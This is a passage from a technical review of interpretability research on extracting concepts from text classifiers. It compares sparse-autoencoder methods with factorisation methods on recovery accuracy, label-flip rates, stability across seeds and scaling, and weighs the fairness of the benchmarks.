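Le Bail and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2025, published in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a language processing conference. They adapted seven language models, with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, to each of the four datasets, producing 28 classifiers. They then used five methods to extract 20 concepts from each classifier. The paper reports averages over the four datasets for each model, and the table shows the average of those figures over the seven models.

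| Method | Recovery accuracy | Conditional label-flip rate | Standardised ConceptSim | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| TopK SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

The plain TopK SAE is not clearly better than the older methods. ICA and HI-Concept recover more labels than it does, HI-Concept's concepts flip three times as many labels, and ConceptSHAP has a higher ConceptSim. ClassifSAE does better than the plain SAE on all three measures. Its advantage therefore comes from the joint classifier and the activation-rate penalty, not from using an SAE alone.

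ClassifSAE ranks third in recovery accuracy, which is impressive given how few concepts it uses. An average text has about two active concepts, compared with about ten for HI-Concept and all 20 for ICA. This makes its explanations much shorter to read, while its recovery accuracy is only one or two percentage points below that of the higher-ranked methods.

The ranking by causal effect depends on using conditional rates. Multiplying each method's label-flip rate by its activation rate gives a rough estimate of its global effect, which is about 11% for HI-Concept, 3% for ICA, 2% for the plain SAE and 1% for ClassifSAE and ConceptSHAP. Conditional rates are fairer to rare concepts, but a user who wants the few concepts that influence the most predictions would not choose ClassifSAE on these figures.

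### Causal effect against interpretability

HI-Concept has the strongest causal effect but a low ConceptSim, while ClassifSAE has the highest ConceptSim but a weaker causal effect. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods do not fully combine a strong causal effect with a high ConceptSim. They also note that HI-Concept, which adds a causality loss to ConceptSHAP's design, has a lower average ConceptSim than ConceptSHAP for all seven models.

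The breadth of the concepts may explain much of this. Suppose one method finds a single concept for all sports articles, while another finds separate concepts for basketball, the Olympics and league tables. Removing the single concept would change the label of most sports articles. Removing "basketball" from a report on an Olympic basketball game might not change its label, because "Olympics" still supports the label Sports. But basketball reports are more alike than sports articles are, so the narrower concept has a higher ConceptSim.

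HI-Concept's concepts are broad partly because of the causality loss, but also because Le Bail and colleagues gave it a lower activation threshold than ConceptSHAP (0.05 instead of at least 0.1). They followed the rule of HI-Concept's developers, which divides one by the number of concepts. Running both methods with the same threshold would show how much of the difference in ConceptSim comes from the causality loss.

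Causal effect and interpretability don't always conflict. ClassifSAE scores higher than ICA, ConceptSHAP and the plain SAE on both, so a better method can improve both at once. The conflict is mainly between the two leading methods, and its size depends heavily on the dataset. These are the conditional label-flip rates, averaged over the seven models:

| Method | AG News | IMDB | TweetEval Offensive | TweetEval Sentiment |
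|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 7.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| HI-Concept | 34.2% | 29.2% | 6.6% | 14.0% |
| TopK SAE | 4.2% | 5.6% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| ClassifSAE | 19.8% | 10.4% | 9.3% | 14.3% |

HI-Concept's lead comes entirely from AG News and IMDB, and ClassifSAE is slightly ahead on the tweets. HI-Concept has a higher rate than ClassifSAE for 14 of the 28 classifiers. Its average is higher because it leads by large margins where it does lead. Its rates range from 0.5% to 81%. Someone choosing a method for a new classifier can't count on HI-Concept having the larger effect.

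ClassifSAE's lead in ConceptSim is also uneven. Le Bail and colleagues write that it scored higher for every combination of model and dataset, but in their detailed results it came first in 22 of the 28. Three of the six exceptions are on IMDB, where the methods hardly differ. Their averages there, before standardisation, all lie between 0.299 and 0.308, and the plain SAE does as well as ClassifSAE. On AG News the averages range from 0.062 for ICA to 0.149 for ClassifSAE. This difference between the datasets is to be expected, because ConceptSim compares texts by topic. The evidence that ClassifSAE's concepts are more interpretable is therefore fairly good for news and weak for film reviews.

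### Training time

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on AG News, ClassifSAE took 14 minutes to train, ConceptSHAP took 46, and HI-Concept took 84. Le Bail and colleagues attribute the difference to ClassifSAE not needing the layers above the cut during training.

But the upper layers can't be the whole explanation, because with BERT only the label head lies above the cut, and ConceptSHAP still took 9 minutes while ClassifSAE took less than 3. The training settings probably account for part of the gap. ConceptSHAP made about 94,000 updates (100 passes through 120,000 articles in batches of 128), while ClassifSAE made 20,000 (10 million hidden states in batches of 500). Larger batches might make ConceptSHAP considerably faster, though they could also change the concepts it finds.

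### How fair are the comparisons?

Both comparisons come from researchers testing their own method. HI-Concept's result in the ClassifSAE benchmark is therefore more convincing than its 2023 result, because Le Bail and colleagues had no stake in its success. No outside group has yet tested ClassifSAE in the same way. ConceptSHAP is at a disadvantage because its poor results come from researchers who used it as a baseline.

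Another such study, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), introduces ECO-Concept, a classifier with built-in concepts. Sun and colleagues scored its concepts and those of baselines including COCKATIEL and ConceptSHAP for meaning, distinctiveness and consistency on seven datasets. COCKATIEL's concepts were more distinct than ConceptSHAP's and at least as consistent on all seven datasets, but they scored higher for meaning on only three. ECO-Concept did best on nearly every score, but it also trains on feedback from a language model about how comprehensible its concepts are.

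In these studies, each winning method trains for something close to the measure on which it wins. HI-Concept trains for the effect of an ablation. ClassifSAE trains less directly for ConceptSim, through the penalty that keeps its concepts narrow. Computing ConceptSim from the top 10% of activations for every method would show whether ClassifSAE's concepts are more coherent or only rarer.

HI-Concept also has a more flexible decoder, a two-layer network rather than the weighted sums used by ICA and the SAEs. This could help it recover labels, but it isn't enough on its own, because ConceptSHAP has the same kind of decoder and recovers fewer labels than ICA. The decoder may also partly explain HI-Concept's higher label-flip rate, since removing one concept can change what the others contribute.

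In their survey of SAE research, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing methods with the same average sparsity, data and supervision, and separating the effect of an edit from the damage done by reconstruction. The ClassifSAE benchmark meets only some of these conditions. All the methods use the same texts and the same number of concepts, but they differ greatly in activation rate and in how much they use the classifier's predictions. ICA doesn't use them at all. It would be useful to add a factorisation method with access to the predicted labels. COCKATIEL would be an obvious candidate because it factorises the texts of each predicted label separately, especially since its factorisation method, NMF, came first in ConSim.

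### Would the same concepts appear again?

All of these rankings come from single training runs. Le Bail and colleagues used the random seed 42 throughout, and Zhao and colleagues used 0. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. For BERT on IMDB, HI-Concept's recovery accuracy was 94.53% in the first version of the HI-Concept study and 92.97% in the second, which may reflect variation between runs or other changes between the versions. Averaging over 28 classifiers removes some of this noise from the ranking, but it doesn't show whether a second run would find the same concepts.

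SAEs that differ only in their random seed often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of such SAEs. Because an SAE's features have no fixed order, they used an algorithm to match features one-to-one across each pair, maximizing overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, and only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

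Some of the features that weren't shared were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only a description of the feature could identify matching texts with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. An SAE can therefore miss understandable concepts, so one run isn't enough for someone auditing a classifier to conclude that a concept is absent.

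It is hard to say how far these figures apply to text classifiers. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller SAEs and in those with fewer active features per input, and both findings suggest more overlap for the SAEs in the ClassifSAE benchmark. But they also found that TopK SAEs were less stable than those with an L1 penalty, and that overlap was lower in the last layer, close to where researchers usually split a classifier to extract concepts.

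A follow-up study is more reassuring about the features that matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, although they compared only decoder directions, which is a less strict test. Features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs contributed far more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than those that reappeared in at most 5%.

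The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and parts of words. As a group, however, they occupied much the same region of the hidden-state space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided up the same information differently. This instability matters for diagnoses like that of the misclassified basketball report, because a concept that responds to "(AFP) AFP" detects this kind of surface detail. With another seed, ClassifSAE might split that detail among several concepts or miss it, even if the classifier relies on it in the same way.

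Factorisation methods can be unstable too. Fel and colleagues tested three of them on image classifiers by repeating the extraction on different subsets of 1,000 images, pairing up the resulting concepts and measuring how much their directions differed. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Instability across three image classifiers |
|---|---|
| k-means | 0.04–0.08 |
| NMF | 0.14–0.17 |
| PCA | 0.38–0.43 |

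PCA gives the same directions every time on the same data, apart from their signs, so a test that changed only the seed would make it look perfectly stable. But if the hidden states vary almost equally in two directions, a small change in the data can rotate both. These scores therefore aren't comparable with the percentages for SAEs, which come from changing the seed and keeping the data the same. A good test for text classifiers would vary both the seed and the data.

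*Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the SAE encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, much as NMF does for a new text, and finds that the features agree more closely across runs. None of these stability studies includes ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept or ClassifSAE. ClassifSAE's joint classifier might make its 20 concepts more stable by tying them to the labels, but several different sets of 20 could predict the labels equally well. Training ClassifSAE on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and AG News takes 14 minutes, so ten seeds would take less than two and a half hours, compared with about 14 hours for HI-Concept.

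## Do general-purpose sparse autoencoders already contain the concepts a classifier needs?

Every method compared so far learns a new set of concepts for each classifier. A developer could avoid this work by reusing an SAE already trained on general text. Google has released a collection of these called Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models, and other groups have released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3. Some have about 16,000 features and others a million, so they could well include features for "basketball" and "stock prices".

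Researchers have mostly tested this idea by building new classifiers on the SAE's features, which is a different task from explaining an existing classifier.

### Explaining a classifier or building one

Explaining an existing classifier requires concepts that reproduce its labels, including its mistakes, and that its upper layers use. A new classifier instead needs features that predict the correct label. The language model supplies these features, and a small linear model makes the decision. The linear model's score is a weighted sum of the features, so anyone can see which ones mattered. But this doesn't show why a different classifier, such as the fine-tuned Pythia-1B, labelled a basketball report as World.

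A general SAE could also work for the first task if the classifier's hidden states resemble those the SAE was trained on. This is most likely when the developer has only added a prompt and not changed the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so the SAE may no longer fit them.

### From token features to a label

A general SAE produces one list of activations per token, and these lists must be combined into one per text. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant and colleagues add up each feature's activations over all tokens, then replace each sum with 1 if it is above 1 and with 0 otherwise. They fit a logistic regression to these binary values.

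In a three-token text, a "basketball" feature with activations of 0, 2.5 and 0.6 has a sum of 3.1, which becomes 1. A "news agency" feature with activations of 0.4, 0 and 0.3 has a sum of 0.7, which becomes 0. The common alternative, max pooling, keeps only each feature's highest activation, here 2.5 and 0.4. The choice matters more for long texts. A feature with an activation of 0.3 on each of five tokens has a sum of 1.5 and counts as present, but its maximum is only 0.3.

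One can also select features before fitting the linear model. The usual rule compares each feature's average activation on positive and negative training texts,

dⱼ = | average of zⱼ over positive texts − average of zⱼ over negative texts |,

and keeps the k features with the largest differences.

### A favourable result

Gallifant and colleagues took features from Gemma Scope SAEs at an early, a middle and a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, 9B and the instruction-tuned 9B. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features for the 2B model and 16,000 or 131,000 for the two 9B models. The tasks were to detect jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts, and toxic text in several languages. The baselines were a classifier based on word counts and a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state.

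The SAE features generally beat both baselines, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) above 0.8. The two 9B models averaged above 0.85, higher than the 2B model, and middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones. For toxic text, the researchers also varied the share of training data used from 10% to 100%. The binarised features scored 0.85–0.90, the hidden state 0.80–0.85, and small selections of features 0.75–0.80.

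The features transferred only partly between languages. A classifier trained on English had an F1 score 15–20% lower on another language than one trained on that language. Across the transfer tests, small selections of features did better on average than the full set, although the full set had the highest scores.

Transfer between models looked better. Features from the 2B model were about as good as the 9B model's own features at predicting whether the instruction-tuned 9B model would answer a question correctly. This may only reflect question difficulty, which a small model can probably detect without representing anything specific to the larger one.

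### A broader test with stronger rivals

An SAE computes its activations from the hidden state, so they can't contain information that the hidden state lacks. With plenty of labelled data, an ordinary probe (a small classifier trained on the hidden state) should therefore be hard to beat. SAE features might still help when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a classifier is less likely to overfit when it uses a few meaningful features instead of thousands of hidden-state values.

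In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this hope on 113 binary classification datasets. They took the last token's hidden state in Gemma 2 9B, selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose mean activations differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five kinds of probe trained directly on the hidden state: logistic regression, regression on PCA components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

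They imagined a developer who tries all the available methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the developer's test results. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the developer would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would fall slightly. The score can fall because a probe can do best on the validation data by luck.

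SAE probes still brought no meaningful gain when Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one label up to 19 times as common as the other. SAE probes did worse on average than plain logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were corrupted, or when the test texts were in a different style or language. The main results for scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data were similar with Llama 3.1 8B.

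One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. This fits the drop between languages that Gallifant and colleagues found.

### One feature per concept

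*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, in which a single SAE feature has to detect a concept. The concepts, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, came from descriptions that a language model had written for Gemma Scope features. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept. The test set also included texts that used a related word in another sense, such as "bank" in the financial sense for a concept about river banks.

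Each supervised method had 144 labelled examples per concept. The simplest, difference-in-means, subtracts the average hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the result as the concept's direction. The SAE had no labelled examples, so it used only the feature that the description belonged to.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| difference-in-means | 0.942 |
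| linear probe | 0.940 |
| asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| PCA | 0.652 |

Using the labelled examples to choose the feature shrinks the SAE's deficit from 0.247 to 0.025. About 90% of the gap therefore came from using the wrong feature for the concept, even though the concepts came from the SAE's own list. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which often focus on single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain a classifier, because readers see the description rather than the direction. However, word counts alone score 0.914, so the better SAE result doesn't show that the feature captures more than vocabulary.

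### Why the results differ

The three studies gave the SAE and its rivals very different resources:

| Study | SAE features per classifier | Tokens used | Labelled training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues | usually all, up to 131,000 | all for the SAE, last one for the hidden state | from 10% of a dataset upwards |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 | last one for both, all for both in a follow-up | 2 to 1,024 |
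| Wu and colleagues | 1 | all for both | 144, but none for the SAE in its basic form |

The second column of numbers one would want to equalise is the tokens. Gallifant and colleagues let the SAE draw on every token but gave the hidden-state baseline only the last one. In their follow-up, Kantamneni and colleagues showed how much this can matter. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. With max pooling for the SAE alone, that rose to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baseline access to all tokens too, with a probe that computes

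score = Σₜ aₜ (hₜ · v), where a = softmax(h₁ · q, h₂ · q, …).

The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what counts as evidence for the label. When this probe was added to the baselines, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. The three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, but the stated sample size is 60, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

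The number of features probably matters too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes improved with more features, but used at most 128 in the main comparisons. They also found that binarising after max pooling made the results worse. A threshold of 1 is much stricter for a maximum than for a sum over a long text, so this doesn't refute the result of Gallifant and colleagues.

The amount of training data explains less of the difference between the two studies' results. In one study, SAE probes didn't improve relative to the baselines even with very few examples, and in the other, their lead stayed about the same with a tenth of the data.

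In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that the choice of baseline matters, but they warn against attributing the whole disagreement to it. The studies also differ in their datasets, feature selection and classifiers, and nobody has varied these one at a time. For now, the evidence against a general accuracy advantage for SAE features is stronger, because it comes from far more datasets and fairer comparisons with the alternatives.

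### A partial defence

If poor descriptions caused much of the deficit in AxBench, better ones should reduce it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this on the benchmark's other task, steering, which means changing hidden states so that the model writes about a chosen concept. They named features using the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature was named "baseball" if it was active mainly on posts with that tag, and on most of them.

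With features selected and named in this way, SAEs steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but less well than simply asking the model to include the concept. Better names may not account for all of the improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered the features for their effect on the model's output and tuned the steering strength for each one. A feature that steers well also may not detect the concept well. In AxBench, choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

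Newer SAE designs have not yet solved the detection problem. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones tended to perform slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Besides accuracy, auditability is a reason to build a classifier on SAE features. A student accused of submitting an AI-written essay should be able to find out what triggered the detector. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors for this purpose in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They max-pooled features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B and fitted a logistic regression to the result.

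They also removed features without a reliable description. Gemini, Google's language model, described each feature in at most 20 words and then used only that description to estimate how active the feature was on other texts. For the strictest detectors in their main comparison, they kept a feature only if these estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the real activations.

Their experiment is especially useful here because it covers both building a classifier and explaining one. They compared a general SAE, the same SAE after further training on the detection texts, and an SAE adapted to a Gemma model that they had fine-tuned as a detector. These are the F1 scores, in percent, on texts from the same collection as the training data and on a separate test set:

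| Detector | Similar texts | New texts | New texts, well-described features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned Gemma, no SAE | 98.0 | 75.2 | – |
| grammar and style features | 77.9 | 72.0 | – |
| general SAE | 91.4 | 88.9 | 80.9 |
| general SAE, further trained | 92.6 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| SAE of the fine-tuned Gemma | 97.5 | 76.1 | 75.4 |

The general SAE is the better basis for a detector that has to handle new texts. But the fine-tuned Gemma's SAE is the better candidate for explaining the fine-tuned Gemma itself, because it does badly where that model does. Similar scores don't prove that the two make the same mistakes. Recovery accuracy would test that directly.

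It is also unclear how much of the general SAE's lead on new texts comes from the SAE itself. Some or all of the lead could come from leaving Gemma's weights unchanged, since fine-tuning can make a model rely on quirks of its training data. A linear probe on the pooled hidden states of the unmodified Gemma would settle this, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The general SAE also loses eight points on new texts without its poorly described features, so part of its performance depends on features that nobody can yet explain reliably.

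The descriptions did expose some shortcuts. The general SAE's strongest features included HTML code and the standard wording of software licences, which have more to do with the kind of document than with who wrote it. In a second experiment, on peer reviews of scientific papers, every trained detector was almost perfect. One feature of the fine-tuned detector responded to double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. An auditor can decide whether such a feature is fair evidence and delete it if not.

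Dugan and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions matched what the detectors used. They asked Gemini to rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time, then compared the change in the detector's score with the change they expected from the feature's importance. The rank correlations were 0.69–0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36–0.62 for the more varied collection.

### What follows from a poor score

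If a probe on the hidden state predicts a label well and a probe on SAE features doesn't, the features have lost some of the relevant information or spread it too thinly for the probe to use. Either problem also makes it harder to explain the label with only 20 features.

The language model may still have a concept that the SAE fails to recover. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that what an SAE recovers depends on its form, its sparsity, its training data and how well its encoder works. Training data is a weak point for general SAEs. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen3 SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* on educational web pages, where offensive tweets are presumably rare. An SAE can also have a general feature for a concept that sometimes stays inactive on texts containing it, because a more specialised feature activates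 instead.

A poor score does not show that the features are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of the model's own concepts might improve a probe only slightly, because ordinary probes already do so well.

A good score can also mislead. In the same study, a single feature separated each of three AG News labels from the other labels with an AUC of about 0.99. Its description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, and the researchers concluded that it was responding to the length of the text. Three labels can't each have the longest or shortest texts, so the differences in length probably arose when the researchers prepared the three datasets. The feature classifies those datasets very well but gives no information about how a model recognises sports news.

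Kantamneni and colleagues stress that ordinary probes can also uncover flaws in a dataset. They ran a probe on millions of tokens of other text and confirmed that a supposed detector of AI writing was mostly reacting to punctuation. SAEs make such searches more convenient because they split the evidence into many features, which often come with descriptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend a well-tuned probe for predicting a known label, and see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want to discover concepts they had not thought of or reuse the same features for many questions.

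Average accuracy is a poor measure of that kind of discovery. Suppose the mark "(AFP) AFP" caused 30 errors among the 7,600 AG News test articles. A feature for the mark would be the most useful one in the SAE for someone trying to understand those errors. But it could raise a new classifier's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, and it would probably not be among the 16 most predictive features.

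## Do the results change with the size and architecture of the classifier?

A method that works for BERT, which has 110 million parameters, may not work for a model seventy times larger. The averages in the ClassifSAE benchmark don't show whether it does, because they combine results from seven language models. The results for the individual models differ a lot, especially for HI-Concept and the plain TopK SAE. But the models differ in much more than size, so size may not be the main reason their results differ.

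### Results for each model

These are the conditional label-flip rates, averaged over the four datasets:

| Model | Parameters | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | TopK SAE | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110M | 6.6% | 29.7% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 435M | 0.5% | 33.8% | 3.4% | 14.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 4.0% | 16.8% | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 1B | 3.9% | 16.8% | 4.3% | 14.9% |
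| GPT-J | 6B | 2.9% | 26.2% | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7B | 3.5% | 16.4% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8B | 2.4% | 7.3% | 16.1% | 17.6% |

HI-Concept's rate falls from 29.7% for BERT to 7.3% for Llama, but not steadily. GPT-J is an exception to the trend because of one dataset, IMDB, where HI-Concept's concepts flipped 59% of labels. These concepts were active on 74% of the reviews on average. Only half the reviews are positive, so most of the concepts must respond to both positive and negative reviews. Without IMDB, GPT-J's average is 15%, within the 9% to 16% range of the other decoder-only models, while the two encoder-only models, BERT and DeBERTa, are still higher at 27% and 37%. This looks more like a difference between architectures than a gradual effect of size.

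HI-Concept's concepts also get broader, from an average activation rate of 39% for BERT to 61% for Llama. A broad concept is barely present in many of the texts that activate it, which lowers its conditional rate. Breadth doesn't fully explain the lower rate, though, because the global effect (the activation rate multiplied by the conditional rate for each dataset) also falls, from roughly 11% for BERT to roughly 4% for Llama.

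The plain SAE's rate instead rises from 2% to 16%. ClassifSAE's varies less, between 10% and 18%, and ICA's stays between 2% and 4%.

Over the whole benchmark, HI-Concept has the strongest causal effect and ClassifSAE has the highest ConceptSim. Both results hold for six of the seven models, but not for Llama. On Llama, both SAEs flip more labels than HI-Concept, and ConceptSHAP has a slightly higher ConceptSim than ClassifSAE (0.210 against 0.208 before standardisation). ConceptSHAP led on the two tweet datasets and ClassifSAE on the other two, so they are nearly tied on ConceptSim.

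The comparison between the two SAEs also changes with the larger models. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that their additions to the plain SAE strengthen its causal effect. This is true of 14 of the 16 classifiers based on the four smaller models, but only 6 of the 12 based on GPT-J, Mistral and Llama.

### Why the plain SAE's large effects need caution

A large ablation effect means little if the reconstruction is poor, and the plain SAE's reconstructions get worse as its effects grow:

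| Model | Numbers in the hidden state | Classifier accuracy | TopK SAE, recovery | TopK SAE, activation rate | ClassifSAE, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 85.0% | 97.4% | 20% | 97.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 1,024 | 86.5% | 98.5% | 29% | 98.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 85.4% | 95.5% | 18% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 85.6% | 98.1% | 21% | 95.9% |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 86.1% | 94.5% | 35% | 97.1% |
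| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4,096 | 78.5% | 91.3% | 45% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4,096 | 82.5% | 88.9% | 42% | 96.4% |

The worst case is Llama on TweetEval Sentiment. The plain SAE recovers only 70.5% of the predictions there, well below the benchmark's minimum of 80%, so nearly a third of the labels change before any ablation. Its features flip 29% of labels, their highest rate in any setting, but many of the reconstructions may be borderline.

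Without this dataset, the plain SAE's average for Llama falls from 16% to 12% and HI-Concept's falls to 5%, so the SAE still has the larger effect.

The poor recovery may not be entirely due to the SAE. Llama's sentiment classifier is the least accurate of the 28, labelling 65.2% of test tweets correctly. ICA, ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept also have their lowest recovery on it, at 84%, 81% and 96%. An uncertain classifier probably has more borderline texts, which makes its labels harder for any method to reproduce.

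The plain SAE's ConceptSim also falls, from 0.31 for BERT to 0.07 for Llama after standardisation. On AG News, Llama's score before standardisation is 0.070, barely above the 0.062 of ICA, whose concepts are active on every text. So the largest model's features change many predictions, but the texts that share a feature have little in common.

The length of the hidden state may be part of the reason. The three models with 4,096 numbers per hidden state have the highest activation rates, the highest label-flip rates and the lowest recovery accuracies. Le Bail and colleagues gave every SAE ten active features and the same amount of training, although Llama's hidden states are more than five times as long as BERT's. An SAE trained this way on long hidden states might learn a few broad directions that help reconstruct the hidden state of almost any text.

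The activation rates fit this explanation. About four of a text's ten active features are among the 20 that the probe selects for BERT, compared with about eight for Llama, so most texts activate the same small group of features in Llama's SAE. Retraining that SAE with more active features, or for longer, would show whether the model or the settings caused the problem. ClassifSAE also has ten active features per text, but it penalizes features that activate on many texts. This keeps the average activation rate near 10% for every model, which may be why its results vary less.

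### Why this is not a scaling law

A scaling law describes how a result changes when only the size of a model changes. In the benchmark, several other things change with it:

- **Architecture.** The two encoder-only models are among the three smallest.
- **The cut.** In the encoder-only models, only the label head lies above the cut. In the decoder-only models, a whole block of layers does.
- **Adaptation to the task.** Researchers fine-tuned the five smaller models, but adapted Mistral and Llama with soft prompts trained on 4,000 texts per dataset. The fine-tuned models saw between 10,000 and 180,000, counting repeats.
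- **Accuracy.** Mistral and Llama are the least accurate classifiers on average. On IMDB, Mistral is right only 81% of the time, while every other model reaches at least 93%.

DeBERTa and Pythia-410M are about the same size, but HI-Concept's label-flip rate is twice as high for DeBERTa. The cut could contribute to this difference. In a decoder-only model, the last block also reads the hidden states of the other tokens, which still contain the information that an ablation has removed from the summary token, so the block may restore some of it. But this should weaken the effect of every method, and ClassifSAE's effect is no weaker for Pythia-410M than for DeBERTa.

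Mistral and Llama are an even closer match, differing by about a billion parameters and having soft prompts and hidden states of the same length. Yet HI-Concept's rate for Mistral is more than twice its rate for Llama, mostly because of AG News (31% against 13%) and IMDB (17% against 0.5%). One training run per classifier is too few to tell how much of such a gap is due to chance.

The comparison between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B is the closest to a controlled one. The two models come from the same family, were fine-tuned on the same number of texts and have almost identical accuracy on all four datasets. HI-Concept's average rate is 16.8% for both, and ClassifSAE's rises only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The plain SAE's rate doubles, but its recovery accuracy improves, unlike in the comparison between BERT and Llama.

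The two Pythia models differ more than their averages suggest. HI-Concept's rate rises from 7% to 20% on AG News and falls from 39% to 25% on IMDB, so the changes nearly cancel out in the average. The larger model also has longer hidden states but fewer layers (16 instead of 24).

An earlier version of the ClassifSAE study contains a longer series. Le Bail and colleagues first tested only Pythia models, in four sizes, on AG News and IMDB, and averaged the results over three training runs. HI-Concept was not yet included. These are the conditional label-flip rates:

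| Method and dataset | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, AG News | 8.1% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| TopK SAE, IMDB | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| ClassifSAE, AG News | 9.9% | 20.2% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| ClassifSAE, IMDB | 9.3% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

Within one model family, the plain SAE's effect shrinks as the model grows, and its recovery accuracy rises from 97.6% to 99.4% on AG News. Both trends are the opposite of those in the seven-model benchmark. The largest model in this series has one billion parameters, so the trends could reverse in larger models. But these results are good evidence that size alone doesn't produce the pattern from BERT to Llama.

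The two versions also show how much the results depend on choices other than the model. Between the versions, the researchers fine-tuned the classifiers again and changed the weights in ClassifSAE's loss. ClassifSAE's rate fell from 33% to 22% for Pythia-1B on AG News and rose from 5% to 17% for Pythia-410M on IMDB. Both shifts are larger than the spread of ClassifSAE's averages across the seven models, which is about eight percentage points.

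In the HI-Concept study, Zhao and colleagues argue that large pretrained models contain more misleading correlations and so benefit more from a method designed to find causes. On IMDB, the average accuracy change for HI-Concept exceeded ConceptSHAP's by 9.8 percentage points with the small transformer trained from scratch and by 9.4 with BERT. On AG News, the margins were 7.1 and 6.1 points. HI-Concept's advantage over ConceptSHAP was no larger for BERT than for a model without pretraining. Only the T5 results support the claim, and they are hard to interpret because several methods failed to produce any valid label with that model.

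### Reading a different layer

Depth complicates comparisons between models, because a cut near the end comes after 11 layers in one model and after 31 in another. Two studies varied the depth of the cut within a single model.

Le Bail and colleagues trained ClassifSAE separately at every layer of two fine-tuned classifiers, Pythia-1B on AG News and GPT-J on TweetEval Offensive. In both, recovery accuracy mostly rose with depth, with a small dip in the middle of GPT-J. ConceptSim also generally improved in the upper layers, but it rose slightly in Pythia's earliest layers and had several peaks in the middle of GPT-J. The researchers suggest that the early rise reflects stable patterns of words or grammar, and that the peaks mark layers where GPT-J has organised the meaning of a tweet but not yet turned it into a label.

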